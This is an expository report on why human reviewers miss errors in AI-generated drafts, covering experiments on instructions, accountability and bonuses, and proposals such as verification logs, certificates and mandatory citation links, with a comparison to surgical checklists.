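People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment by the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find a target tend to stop looking sooner. Naito expects the same of people who review AI output. Reading a brief is different from scanning a picture, so the size of the effect may not carry over. If the effect did carry over, *d* would fall along with *e*, and review would become less effective just as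 people had less reason to do it. Rarity cannot be the only problem, because faulty drafts were common in Biro's simulation and the physicians still missed most of them.

Reliable AI may also leave reviewers without the skill to recognise a failure. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a model in which people lose skill while AI does the work and regain some when it fails. To keep their skill constant, they must do a share of cases themselves, and that share rises as failures become rarer because people get less practice from them. The model implies that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from AI, so a department would lose much of the time it had hoped to save.

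Even reviewers who want to check carefully can have too much work to do so. The best evidence comes from patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after some promotions. Research that Naito cites found that they then searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. The lost time is a plausible cause, because the examiners' added experience should have improved their work. Ben Green, who studies the oversight of government algorithms, made the same point about people who review automated decisions to ban email accounts. He told the Financial Times that they are "on a tight schedule" with many cases, in comments reprinted in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

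Hiring more reviewers may help less than managers expect. Naito calculates that if review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once gives reviewers only 2.6 more years before they fall behind. Demand can also jump suddenly. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

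Fluent text gives the reviewer no cue that something is wrong. People tend to judge text true when it is easy to read, and language models write fluently whether or not they are accurate. Inexperienced human writers often show their uncertainty in clumsy wording or gaps, which prompt an editor to look closer. But a court case invented by a chatbot has a plausible name and a properly formatted reference. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of verification onto the user, because the output can look competent without being accurate.

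Adding sources can make this worse. Kasneci and Kasneci describe "legitimacy laundering", in which retrieved documents make a conclusion seem authoritative even though the cited passages don't support it. They also describe "uncertainty laundering", in which signs of doubt about a weakly supported answer disappear as it is turned into a polished document. Labeling content as AI-generated doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes people more suspicious in general without helping them tell true statements from false ones. In experiments that Naito cites, people rated the same content as less accurate when a label attributed it to AI, whether or not it was true.

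Reviewers who see the AI's answer first can also end up relying on it instead of their own judgment. *The Institutional Window* cites a 2023 study in which correct ratings by inexperienced readers of medical images fell from 79.7% to 19.8% under the influence of an AI suggestion. That drop is too large to be the result of a few careless readers.

Reviewers may also check less because someone else shares the job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiment, students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought nobody else was listening sought help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it. Approving a document is much less dramatic, but a drafter, a manager and a minister who all sign it can each assume that one of the others checked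 the references.

Incentives can also lead people to approve output without checking it. Suppose two people review output with a 10% error rate, and a check is worth $100 to either of them if the other does nothing. If one reviewer's check will remove 80% of the errors, a second check of the same quality is worth only $20, which is less than it costs. Each reviewer therefore prefers to leave the checking to the other, and if both expect the other to do it, neither does.

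Even someone working alone can feel little responsibility for the outcome. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a system without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than people who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and a drone crash. The finding is about how responsible people felt, and people who feel less responsible may still check carefully. But it suggests that a reviewer who cannot reject an output has little reason to study it.

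### Green's study of 41 oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021, revised 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others stress that officials may override the algorithm, or require their involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that all these approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot.

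In an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. The algorithm influenced the decisions even though people made the final ones.

Green's second criticism follows from the first. Officials who believe a human will catch the errors can adopt a flawed or controversial system without fixing it. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the decision.

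Green proposes overseeing the institution in two stages instead of relying on individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system. An agency that could not show that its staff catch errors would have to find another safeguard or give up the algorithm.

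Policy has mostly gone against Green's remedy. Spatola wrote in May 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was quickly becoming the default safeguard in American government. Green's remedy is also slow. It is better suited to a system that will score thousands of benefit claims than to a chatbot that one official uses to tidy a bibliography, since no public body could vote on every such use.

Green's evidence also applies more directly to predictions than to drafts. An official who sees a risk score has no way to check whether the defendant will commit a crime, but anyone with a legal database can look up whether a case exists. People sometimes do that kind of checking very well. The transcriptionists who corrected dictated medical notes, for example, removed most of the serious errors. Green's conclusion that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too broad for AI drafting, although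 his demand for evidence seems right there too.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Since 2025, researchers have largely accepted that oversight often fails and have asked what would make it work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on an account in which an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, enough self-control to stay attentive, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer whose manager expects everything to go out by five o'clock may know exactly what is wrong with a draft and still lack the power to change the outcome.

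*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers whose expertise matches the output and who don't benefit from approving it. The second condition would prevent a developer from being the only person to approve code from an AI agent they had started. The paper also proposes rotating people between tasks, making them practise without AI, and watching for patterns of careless approval. Unlike penalties, rotation and practice address fatigue and lost skill.

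Other proposals concern what the reviewer sees. Kasneci and Kasneci want systems to show the exact passages that support a claim and to separate evidence from inference. They also want operators to justify important decisions in their own words. Showing the passage lowers *k* because the reviewer no longer has to search for it, but the reviewer still has to read it. Requiring a written justification makes it harder to approve output without thinking, although an operator could have a chatbot write the justification.

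*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends saving individual review for decisions that are high-value or affect vulnerable people, because reviewers who must approve everything stop checking properly as volume grows. Under this approach, people review fewer outputs but catch more of the errors that matter most. This seems sensible if the organisation can identify those cases in advance, but Deloitte's invented references entered during formatting, a task that most managers would have considered low-risk.

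These proposals are more practical than Green's, but most are recommendations based on reasoning. An agency that gives its reviewers time, training and authority has removed several known causes of failure. It would still have to measure how many errors the reviewers catch to meet Green's standard of evidence.

### Which rules address which causes

The rules now in use mostly work on responsibility and penalties. They do much less about workload, rare errors and fluent text.

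| Rule | What it can change | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI | Removes AI errors if people obey | Every cause, for people who use AI anyway |
| Disclosure rule | Alerts readers, who may look harder and so raise *q* | The author's workload and the cost of checking |
| Certification | Names a responsible person and makes a false statement punishable | Workload, rare errors and fluent text |
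| General duty of accuracy | Attaches a penalty, *F*, to errors | Workload, and uncertainty about what to check |
| Requirement to check against a named source | Makes the reviewer look beyond the fluent text | The time needed, which it may increase |
| Requirement for competent reviewers with authority and support, as in Article 26 | Can reduce workload and lack of expertise | Rare errors, and the temptation to skip a check |

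A disclosure rule can also spread responsibility. If authors expect a declaration to prompt opposing lawyers to check a document, as Canada's Federal Court hoped it would, they have less reason to check it first themselves. A certificate avoids this by making one person responsible, but only if the others who worked on the document don't rely on that person's signature instead of taking care themselves.

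Larger penalties and spot audits can give reviewers more reason to check, but they don't give reviewers more time. An employer that raises the penalty *F* while doubling the number of drafts may make reviewers more anxious without getting them to check more. Article 26 comes closest to addressing the lack of time, but it doesn't limit how many outputs one person may approve in an hour.

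## Do instructions, accountability and bonuses make people check more?

Most review rules tell people to check AI output and hold them responsible if they don't. Psychologists began testing both measures in the 1990s by having people fly simulators with imperfect computer assistants. In these experiments and later ones, general instructions and warnings have usually done little. Telling people which mistakes to expect has worked better, though not every time.

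### Telling people that they must verify

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever one of 100 events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced the events. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

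The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An employer could reasonably adopt such an aid and still find its staff much worse at catching what the aid missed.

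Skitka's next experiment came closer to testing a review rule. It involved 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs, all with the aid. Skitka told some students that they could check its recommendations against the instruments and told others that they had to. A third group also had to check, but first learned how to avoid the two typical mistakes, which are missing what the aid doesn't announce and following its wrong advice. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation.

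Students who could choose whether to check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.31 for those required to check and 2.59 for those taught about the typical mistakes. The training made a statistically significant difference, but the duty to verify, the on-screen reminder and a second crew member did not. With only about 32 crews in each training group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the duty alone.

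None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that the students missed. An instruction to verify every recommendation does not apply when there is no recommendation. Doctors have the same difficulty noticing what AI visit notes leave out.

### Holding people accountable

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that accountability could reduce automation bias in a flight simulator. According to *Check the box!* (2023), a later experiment on hiring, this happened when they held people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but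 accountability eliminated the difference.

Accountability did not have the same effect on professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that imposing it on pilots in a simulator did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since a conscientious pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to double-check. Imposing accountability may have had little effect because the pilots already felt responsible before the experiment. If so, a certificate may add little for lawyers who already take their duty of accuracy seriously.

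Reminding people of their responsibility also failed to make them check more in a hiring study. In *Check the box!*, people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some had read that the system could make errors, some that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest just general information. The warning about errors did increase checking. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, although this is only a correlation.

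A later hiring experiment found less evidence that warnings help. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, examined how the quality of people's choices depended on how much of the available information they searched. Neither reminding people of their responsibility nor explaining the AI's shortcomings changed that relationship.

These experiments differ too much to show why accountability sometimes works. One plausible explanation is that people check more when they expect someone to judge their accuracy than when they are only told that they are responsible. Many sign-offs resemble the second case, because the signer accepts responsibility but has little reason to expect that anyone will look up the citations.

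Accountability can make results worse if the evaluator looks at the wrong thing. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour platform, to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator helped decide who would be invited back for better pay. For some workers, the evaluator saw only their accuracy. For others, the evaluator also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

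Workers adopted the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases when their reliance on it was visible, compared with 30.5% when it was private. Those whose reliance was visible spent about 10% longer on their own first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and their final answers were less accurate (76.4%, compared with 79.1%). This happened even though they knew the evaluator was supposed to consider only expected accuracy. An employer who treats frequent disagreement with the AI as a sign of careful review may therefore get more disagreement but no better review.

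### Warnings about AI errors

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to wrong answers from AI, including several with language models. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnosis. Those who saw the standard warning that it can make mistakes took its advice about as readily as those who saw no warning. In another, researchers made people more sceptical of AI in general, but AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

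More specific information seems to help. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people who learned where an AI system tended to fail became better at detecting its errors in three kinds of task. This agrees with Skitka's training result. A law firm, for example, could tell staff that chatbots often invent quotations from real cases, instead of telling them to "check AI output carefully".

People relied less on an AI system's wrong answers when the answers came with sources, but explanations without sources made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

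Most of these experiments measured whether people relied on the AI's answer, not whether they looked anything up. Someone who rejects an answer out of general suspicion looks the same in the data as someone who found the error. The difference matters to an employer because a suspicious reviewer who never opens the source will also reject good work.

Another approach makes people think before they can accept an AI suggestion. *When Thinking Pays Off* lists such "forcing functions" among the methods with promising results, but notes that people still rely too much on AI. No experiment appears to have tested whether naming a reviewer or requiring a checklist helps people find errors in text written by a language model.

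### When reporting an error takes more work

Reviewers usually have to fix any error they find, which gives them a reason to overlook errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and judged whether a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had in fact written the figures, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of task.

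The experiment varied three things independently, which produced eight groups:

- Some workers who flagged a figure as wrong had to enter the correct value, while others only had to flag it.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Workers who had to supply the correct value flagged fewer of both the wrong figures and the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics and the time they spent.

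The abstract of the Harvard Data Science Review version mentions only the missed errors, which makes the requirement sound more harmful than it was. The extra work may have discouraged some people from reporting errors they had noticed, and made others look again before they rejected a correct figure. Whether fewer wrong rejections make up for more missed errors depends on the job. In a court filing, accepting an invented case is much worse than looking up a real one twice, so a law firm should care more about the missed errors.

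Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge whether the output is correct and another could fix the errors the first group flags. That would remove the reason to leave errors unflagged, but it would cost more, and the second group would have to read the material too.

How often workers caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on any of the three experimental changes. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions to count, and instructions and bonuses cannot supply that knowledge.

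Workers who had just seen three wrong figures were no more vigilant afterwards, catching about as many later errors as those who had seen three correct ones. Their existing opinions of AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 who had completed a survey a week earlier, people sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics could explain the result. Still, a company that lets its keenest AI users volunteer as reviewers may be choosing people who miss more errors.

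### Paying people to get it right

The bonus in Beck's experiment had no meaningful effect, possibly because it was so small. Each worker had a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, worth an average of 7.5 pence, on top of a fee of £1.95. The workers may also have been trying their best already, or lacked the knowledge to do better.

A more generous scheme had a clear effect. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gave 450 people reasoning problems and a chatbot they could consult. The chatbot was set up to give wrong answers to some of the problems. One group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The control group received neither the reward nor the feedback.

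When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those with the reward and feedback rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had not become more suspicious of its answers in general. But they still followed most of the wrong answers. They answered correctly 45.5% of the time on problems where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a problem they had to solve without it.

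Shaw and Nave did not test the money and the feedback separately, so either could have produced the improvement. The feedback would be hard to reproduce at work, because an employer who could immediately tell reviewers whether each output was right would not need them to review it.

A bonus can also reward people for appearing to check. *When Thinking Pays Off* divided 180 people into three groups and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with AI advice. One group earned £0.06 for each correct answer, however they reached it. The other two groups earned £0.03 for each correct answer, plus a bonus if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. One of these groups could earn a £0.03 bonus on every image, while the other could earn £0.06, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

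| Result | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying the image | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve the image but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer far less often, but accuracy hardly changed. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, though they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally be indistinguishable from chance.

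Some people who chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer must have worked it out themselves. But several admitted choosing to solve images only to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. An organisation that measured checking by counting "independent" decisions would have recorded a huge improvement. A bonus for each completed review form would encourage the same behaviour.

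### What carries over to lawyers, editors and doctors

In most of these experiments, an online worker who overlooked an error lost at most a few pence or a small bonus, whereas a lawyer can be fined and a doctor can harm a patient. Professionals may therefore check more than the participants did, although most lawyers caught with invented citations pay no financial penalty.

Expertise should help reviewers catch errors that depend on specialist rules, which Beck's workers mostly missed. But physicians in the messaging simulation still missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Experts also tend to have less time. In another experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds for each problem. The time limit reduced accuracy with the chatbot available from 51.9% to 38.9%. These participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people without a time limit,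 so the deadline apparently hurt their own reasoning more than it increased their trust in the chatbot. A 30-second limit on one puzzle is very different from a workday with too many drafts to review.

The experiments were also short. Skitka's first flight simulation lasted a little over an hour, Beck's workers judged ten figures, and the image task took five minutes. People who follow an instruction for an hour may stop paying attention to it after six months. Participants also saw errors far more often than most reviewers do. More than half of the seven figures that counted in Beck's experiment were wrong. These experiments therefore don't show whether a warning or bonus would keep people checking when errors are much rarer.

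The difference between general and specific instructions seems more likely to hold in other settings than any particular percentage. It appeared in flight simulators and in several tasks with modern AI. The explanation is simple, since a person who knows that invented quotations are common knows to look quotations up. The findings on bonuses are a less certain guide because they varied with the size of the reward and with what people had to do to earn it.

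### Has anyone tested a review rule at work?

No published field experiment appears to have randomly assigned a duty to check AI output inside an organisation, though several have come close. ICML's trial, as Kim and colleagues describe it, compared rules on when reviewers could use a language model, not rules on checking its output. Almog's experiment used real paid work but varied what the evaluator could see.

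*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment with 647 customer service workers at the Chinese company Alibaba. For 17 days in August 2024, workers in one group supervised an AI agent that handled some of their chats, while the others handled such chats themselves. Everyone who had the agent also had to supervise it, so the experiment could measure the combined effect of the agent and the supervision, but not the effect of supervision alone.

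An organisation could test a review rule by applying it to only some teams, then comparing how many errors each group missed. Suppose reviewers normally miss 60% of errors and the rule reduces that to 50%. If each faulty draft contained one error, researchers would need about 390 faulty drafts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would need more if the same reviewer handled many drafts, because one careless reviewer could affect many of the results. A large hospital or law firm might produce enough faulty drafts within months, but it would first need a reliable way to identify them.

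## Can a certificate or verification log prove that someone checked?

Reviewers who skip a check save its full cost only if they can fake the proof for free. In the earlier model, a self-interested reviewer checks when the expected penalty that a check avoids, e × d × q × F, exceeds the cost of checking, *k*. Let *r* be the cost of recording an honest check and *f* the cost of producing the same record without checking. The condition becomes

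e × d × q × F > k + r − f.

Suppose a check costs $40 and avoids an expected penalty of $20. If the only proof is a tick box, the cost of honest proof (*r*) and the cost of faking it (*f*) are both close to zero, so the reviewer skips the check. If proof costs an honest reviewer $5 but costs $30 to fake, skipping saves only $15, which is less than the expected penalty, so checking becomes worthwhile. Good proof therefore costs much less to produce honestly than to fake.

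### Five kinds of proof

This table ranks common kinds of proof from the easiest to fake to the hardest:

| Proof | What someone who has not checked must do |
|---|---|
| Ticked box | Click once |
| Signed certificate | Sign a false statement and risk a penalty for it |
| Log entry with the source and time | Make up a plausible entry for every item |
| Automatic record of documents opened | Open every source, without reading it |
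| Copy of the source passage | Find the passage, or invent one that anybody with the source can disprove |

Signing a certificate takes no more effort than ticking a box, so the certificate's advantage depends on the penalty for signing falsely. Courts still rely on certificates, including the Tenth Circuit in the new rule that Henderson reports. A handwritten log used to take some effort to fake, but a chatbot can now produce a hundred plausible entries in seconds.

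Automatic records are harder to fake than records people write themselves. Audit logs in hospitals' medical record systems, for example, already show when a clinician opened a message. But opening a document doesn't prove that someone read it, since a lawyer can open 30 cases in a minute without reading any of them.

A copied passage is the best of the five because a second person can quickly search for it in the source. The reviewer has to copy it from the original, though, since Edwards's false quotations at *Ars Technica* came from asking a chatbot about the text. A reviewer can also copy a real passage without considering whether it supports the claim.

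### What a log line would show

A verification log records what someone checked, when, and against which source. The example below uses two real errors, but the initials, times and draft numbers are invented. The legal error comes from a Delaware brief that cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for a principle that does not appear in it. The news error is one of the false quotations in the *Ars Technica* article.

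| Field | Legal citation | News quotation | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement checked | Page 9: company fiduciaries usually share its financial interests | "the boundary between human intent and machine output" | Which claim the check covered |
| Source opened | *Perconti*, 2002 WL 982419, full opinion | Shambaugh's blog post, saved copy | Whether the checker used the original or a summary |
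| Passage found | None; the case concerns personal use of corporate funds | None; no match for the phrase | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Action | Removed the citation | Removed the quotation | Whether the check changed the draft |
| Checker | A.B. | C.D. | Whom to ask, and whether they also wrote the draft |
| Time | 14:05–14:17 | 16:20–16:23 | Whether the check took a believable amount of time |
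| Draft | Version 7 | Version 3 | Whether anyone edited the text afterwards |

Some signs of faking appear only across many entries. A log would be suspicious if it recorded thirty long opinions as read in the ten minutes before a deadline, or if it showed that reviewers never found an error. If 2% of an AI system's citations are wrong, the chance that 300 citations contain no errors is about one in 430. An auditor would need to know the system's real error rate to use this test, and reviewers could also find no errors because a batch of drafts was unusually good.

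### Records of AI use and records of checking

Most existing record-keeping rules would not produce a log like this, because they cover how people used AI rather than whether they checked the work. A lawyer could save every prompt without ever opening a cited case, while one who checked every citation in a brief written without AI would have no prompts to save.

Magistrate Judge Kang requires people who use AI to keep their prompts. The Northern District of California's *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Peter H. Kang* (2023) lists prompts as one way to prove compliance with the order. A log of checks would presumably help too, since failure to confirm a citation is grounds for sanctions, but prompts are the only example the order gives. Kang was still using the order in May 2026, when he applied it to the matters referred to him in 28 related lawsuits over video games,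 according to EDRM (2026).

The Northern District of California's *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín* (2025) requires the lead trial lawyer to certify that they personally verified any AI-generated content, and requires lawyers to keep all their prompts. The prompts are a record of AI use, but the order requires no evidence of checking beyond the lawyer's word.

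New South Wales asks for more detail from expert witnesses who have permission to use AI. Under the practice note reproduced in the District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), they must name the program and version, and besides their prompts, they may have to list default values and any variables they set. Another expert could use these details to try to repeat a statistical analysis and so check the result, but repeating a prompt that produced prose would not show whether the prose was true.

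Judge Cronan of the Southern District of New York comes closer to requiring a record of checking. According to Yeary, he requires filers to describe "in detail the steps taken to verify" AI-generated authorities and facts. An honest description is harder to write than a bare certificate, but a filer can still make up the steps.

The Delaware court that dealt with the *Perconti* citation had to ask for both kinds of record afterward. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), it ordered the lawyer to explain who had typed the prompts and how the output got into the brief. It also asked what instructions the paralegal had received, which tools they had used to check citations, and whether lawyers had verified the cited text. The lawyer had already admitted that nobody verified the AI output before filing. The court later fined him $2,500 but did not penalize his firm,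 according to the Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

No newsroom or publisher appears to have published a rule requiring a line-by-line log of checks on AI output. ICLR requires reviewers to submit their exchanges with a chatbot and their own first assessment. These submissions mainly record AI use, although the assessment is some evidence that the reviewer thought independently.

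### Compulsory links to every authority

In the National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025), Oliver Roberts proposes a "Hyperlink Rule". Every citation to a case, statute or regulation would need a working link to an official source or a reputable legal database. He argues that a lawyer who tries to add the link will discover that an invented case doesn't exist. New York's Commercial Division adopted a similar rule in 2020, before chatbots became common, allowing its judges to require links to legal authorities.

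Charlotin supports mandatory hyperlinks because the extra step should catch obvious errors. Tyler Maulsby, who represented one of the lawyers in *Mata*, is less convinced, pointing out in Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* that AI can invent web addresses too, and that lawyers neglect to open the links that leading legal AI tools already provide. A court could detect invented addresses by testing the links automatically. It is harder to make sure that lawyers check the cases, because a program can insert every link without a person looking at any of them.

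eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026) adds that AI often cites real cases for content they don't contain, which a working link would not reveal. Roberts accepts that lawyers could still misdescribe real authorities under his rule. Even so, links would make those errors cheaper for judges and opponents to find. That raises *q*, the chance that someone traces an error to the person who signed, and gives lawyers more reason to check before filing.

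### Ryan Walter's "citation authentication"

Walter's proposal in the National Law Review would require lawyers to download every case they cite and attach the copies to the filing in an "authentication folder". The court's electronic filing system would compare the table of authorities with the folder and reject the filing if any case was missing, so courts would no longer have to wait for someone to notice an invented case.

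A chatbot can write the text of an invented case, so such a case could pass, although Walter reasons that it never could because it has no text. When the judge in *Mata* ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions they had cited, they filed copies that ChatGPT had made up. The filing system would therefore have to compare each attachment with a trusted database, not just confirm that a document with the right name was there. With that database, it could look up the citations itself, and lawyers wouldn't need to attach anything.

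Courts could extend the system by having a program search each attached case for the words quoted from it. The proposals would then catch different errors:

| Error | Working link | Genuine copy attached | Copy attached and quotations searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Real case cited for something it does not say | Missed | Missed | Missed |

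Walter's system would have rejected the brief in *Doe* because it cited two non-existent cases. The lawyer could then have removed those citations and refiled the brief with the false quotations from real cases still in place.

Even a search for quotations would not have caught the errors left in the corrected Delaware brief. After the other side exposed the original errors, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law. The brief cited *Perconti*, a real case, so a link to it would work and a copy would pass. Someone had to read the opinion to see that it was about something else.

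### People without lawyers

Roberts exempts people who represent themselves unless a judge orders otherwise. That spares them a burden, but his rule would leave out the largest group of offenders, who account for 59% of the American cases in Vaquill's analysis. Walter refers to "any attorney filing" in describing his requirement but does not say whether it would apply to people without lawyers.

Applying either rule to them would also cause problems. Daniel Ho of Stanford told Law360 that links often lead to expensive legal databases that not every lawyer can use, and most people without lawyers have even less access. Walter replies that people can download cases without advanced research tools and should be opening them anyway. That is fair for a lawyer with a database subscription, but someone who needs five minutes to find and save each of 20 cases would spend an hour and 40 minutes on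 the folder before reading anything.

Automatically rejecting filings is riskier than the extra work. If a filing system made the same mistakes as ICLR's reference checker and rejected real citations, someone could miss a deadline and lose their case. For people without lawyers, a court could instead accept the filing, list the citations it could not find and allow a few days to correct them. This would take court staff some time, but it would also warn people, when they most need to know, that chatbots invent cases.

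### What happened with surgical checklists

Hospitals have tested a similar kind of record for much longer. Surgical teams using the World Health Organization's checklist stop before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. Someone then records that the team completed the checklist.

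The first large study, by Haynes and colleagues in 2009, covered eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced the checklist, and complications fell from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Both rates fell even though teams did not complete every item.

Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to adopt checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted one. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so a modest benefit is possible, but it is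 very unlikely that checklists halved deaths.

There are several plausible explanations for the difference:

- The 2009 study had no comparison group, so other improvements at the same hospitals may have inflated the result.
- Ontario's patients were already less likely to die, which left less room for improvement.
- Three months may be too short for surgical teams to change how they work.
- The hospitals in the first study may have benefited from a wider change in culture that an official requirement did not reproduce.
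- Ontario's staff may have recorded checks that they did not do.

Lucian Leape of Harvard favoured the last explanation in an editorial published with the Ontario study. The Hospitalist's headline, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, indicates that he doubted the hospitals' own figures.

Direct observation elsewhere makes that doubt reasonable. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot* compared medical records with video of 45 gynaecological operations in 2021. The records showed 89% of checklist items as completed, but the video showed 47%. If both figures cover the same items, staff recorded at least 42 of every 100 items as complete when the video didn't show them being done. Staff may have completed some of these in ways the camera didn't capture, and one operating room can't represent all hospitals. But *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*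 (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) also found shortfalls when trained observers watched 854 checklist procedures at ten hospitals, although Colorado hospitals had reported that using the checklist was standard practice.

*Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found a checklist in 93% of patients' charts, but staff had filled in every item in only 22%. The paper also cites research by van Klei and colleagues, which found that the odds of death were 56% lower when staff completed the checklist, with no significant reduction when they left it incomplete. Doing the checks may save lives, but teams may also leave checklists unfinished in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

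The Ontario result alone can't show that staff faked their checks. The video study is more useful for judging AI logs because it measured the record and the work separately. The completion rate was nearly twice as high in the hospital records as on the video, and an employer that counts ticks on an AI review form could overestimate completion in the same way.

### When a log is worth keeping

No published experiment appears to have tested whether verification logs make people catch more AI errors. The surgical studies and the incentive model suggest that a log is most likely to help when people fill it in as they work, must copy something from the source, and think someone may look at it. If they can complete it from memory just before a deadline, it mostly records their claim that they checked.

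Even a good log takes time to keep. If each entry takes two minutes, a brief with 30 authorities needs an extra hour, and a firm that files 200 such briefs a year needs 200 hours. It might be better to spend some of that time reading the cases. Software can shorten the work by recording the source, the time and the draft version automatically, so the checker only has to select the passage.

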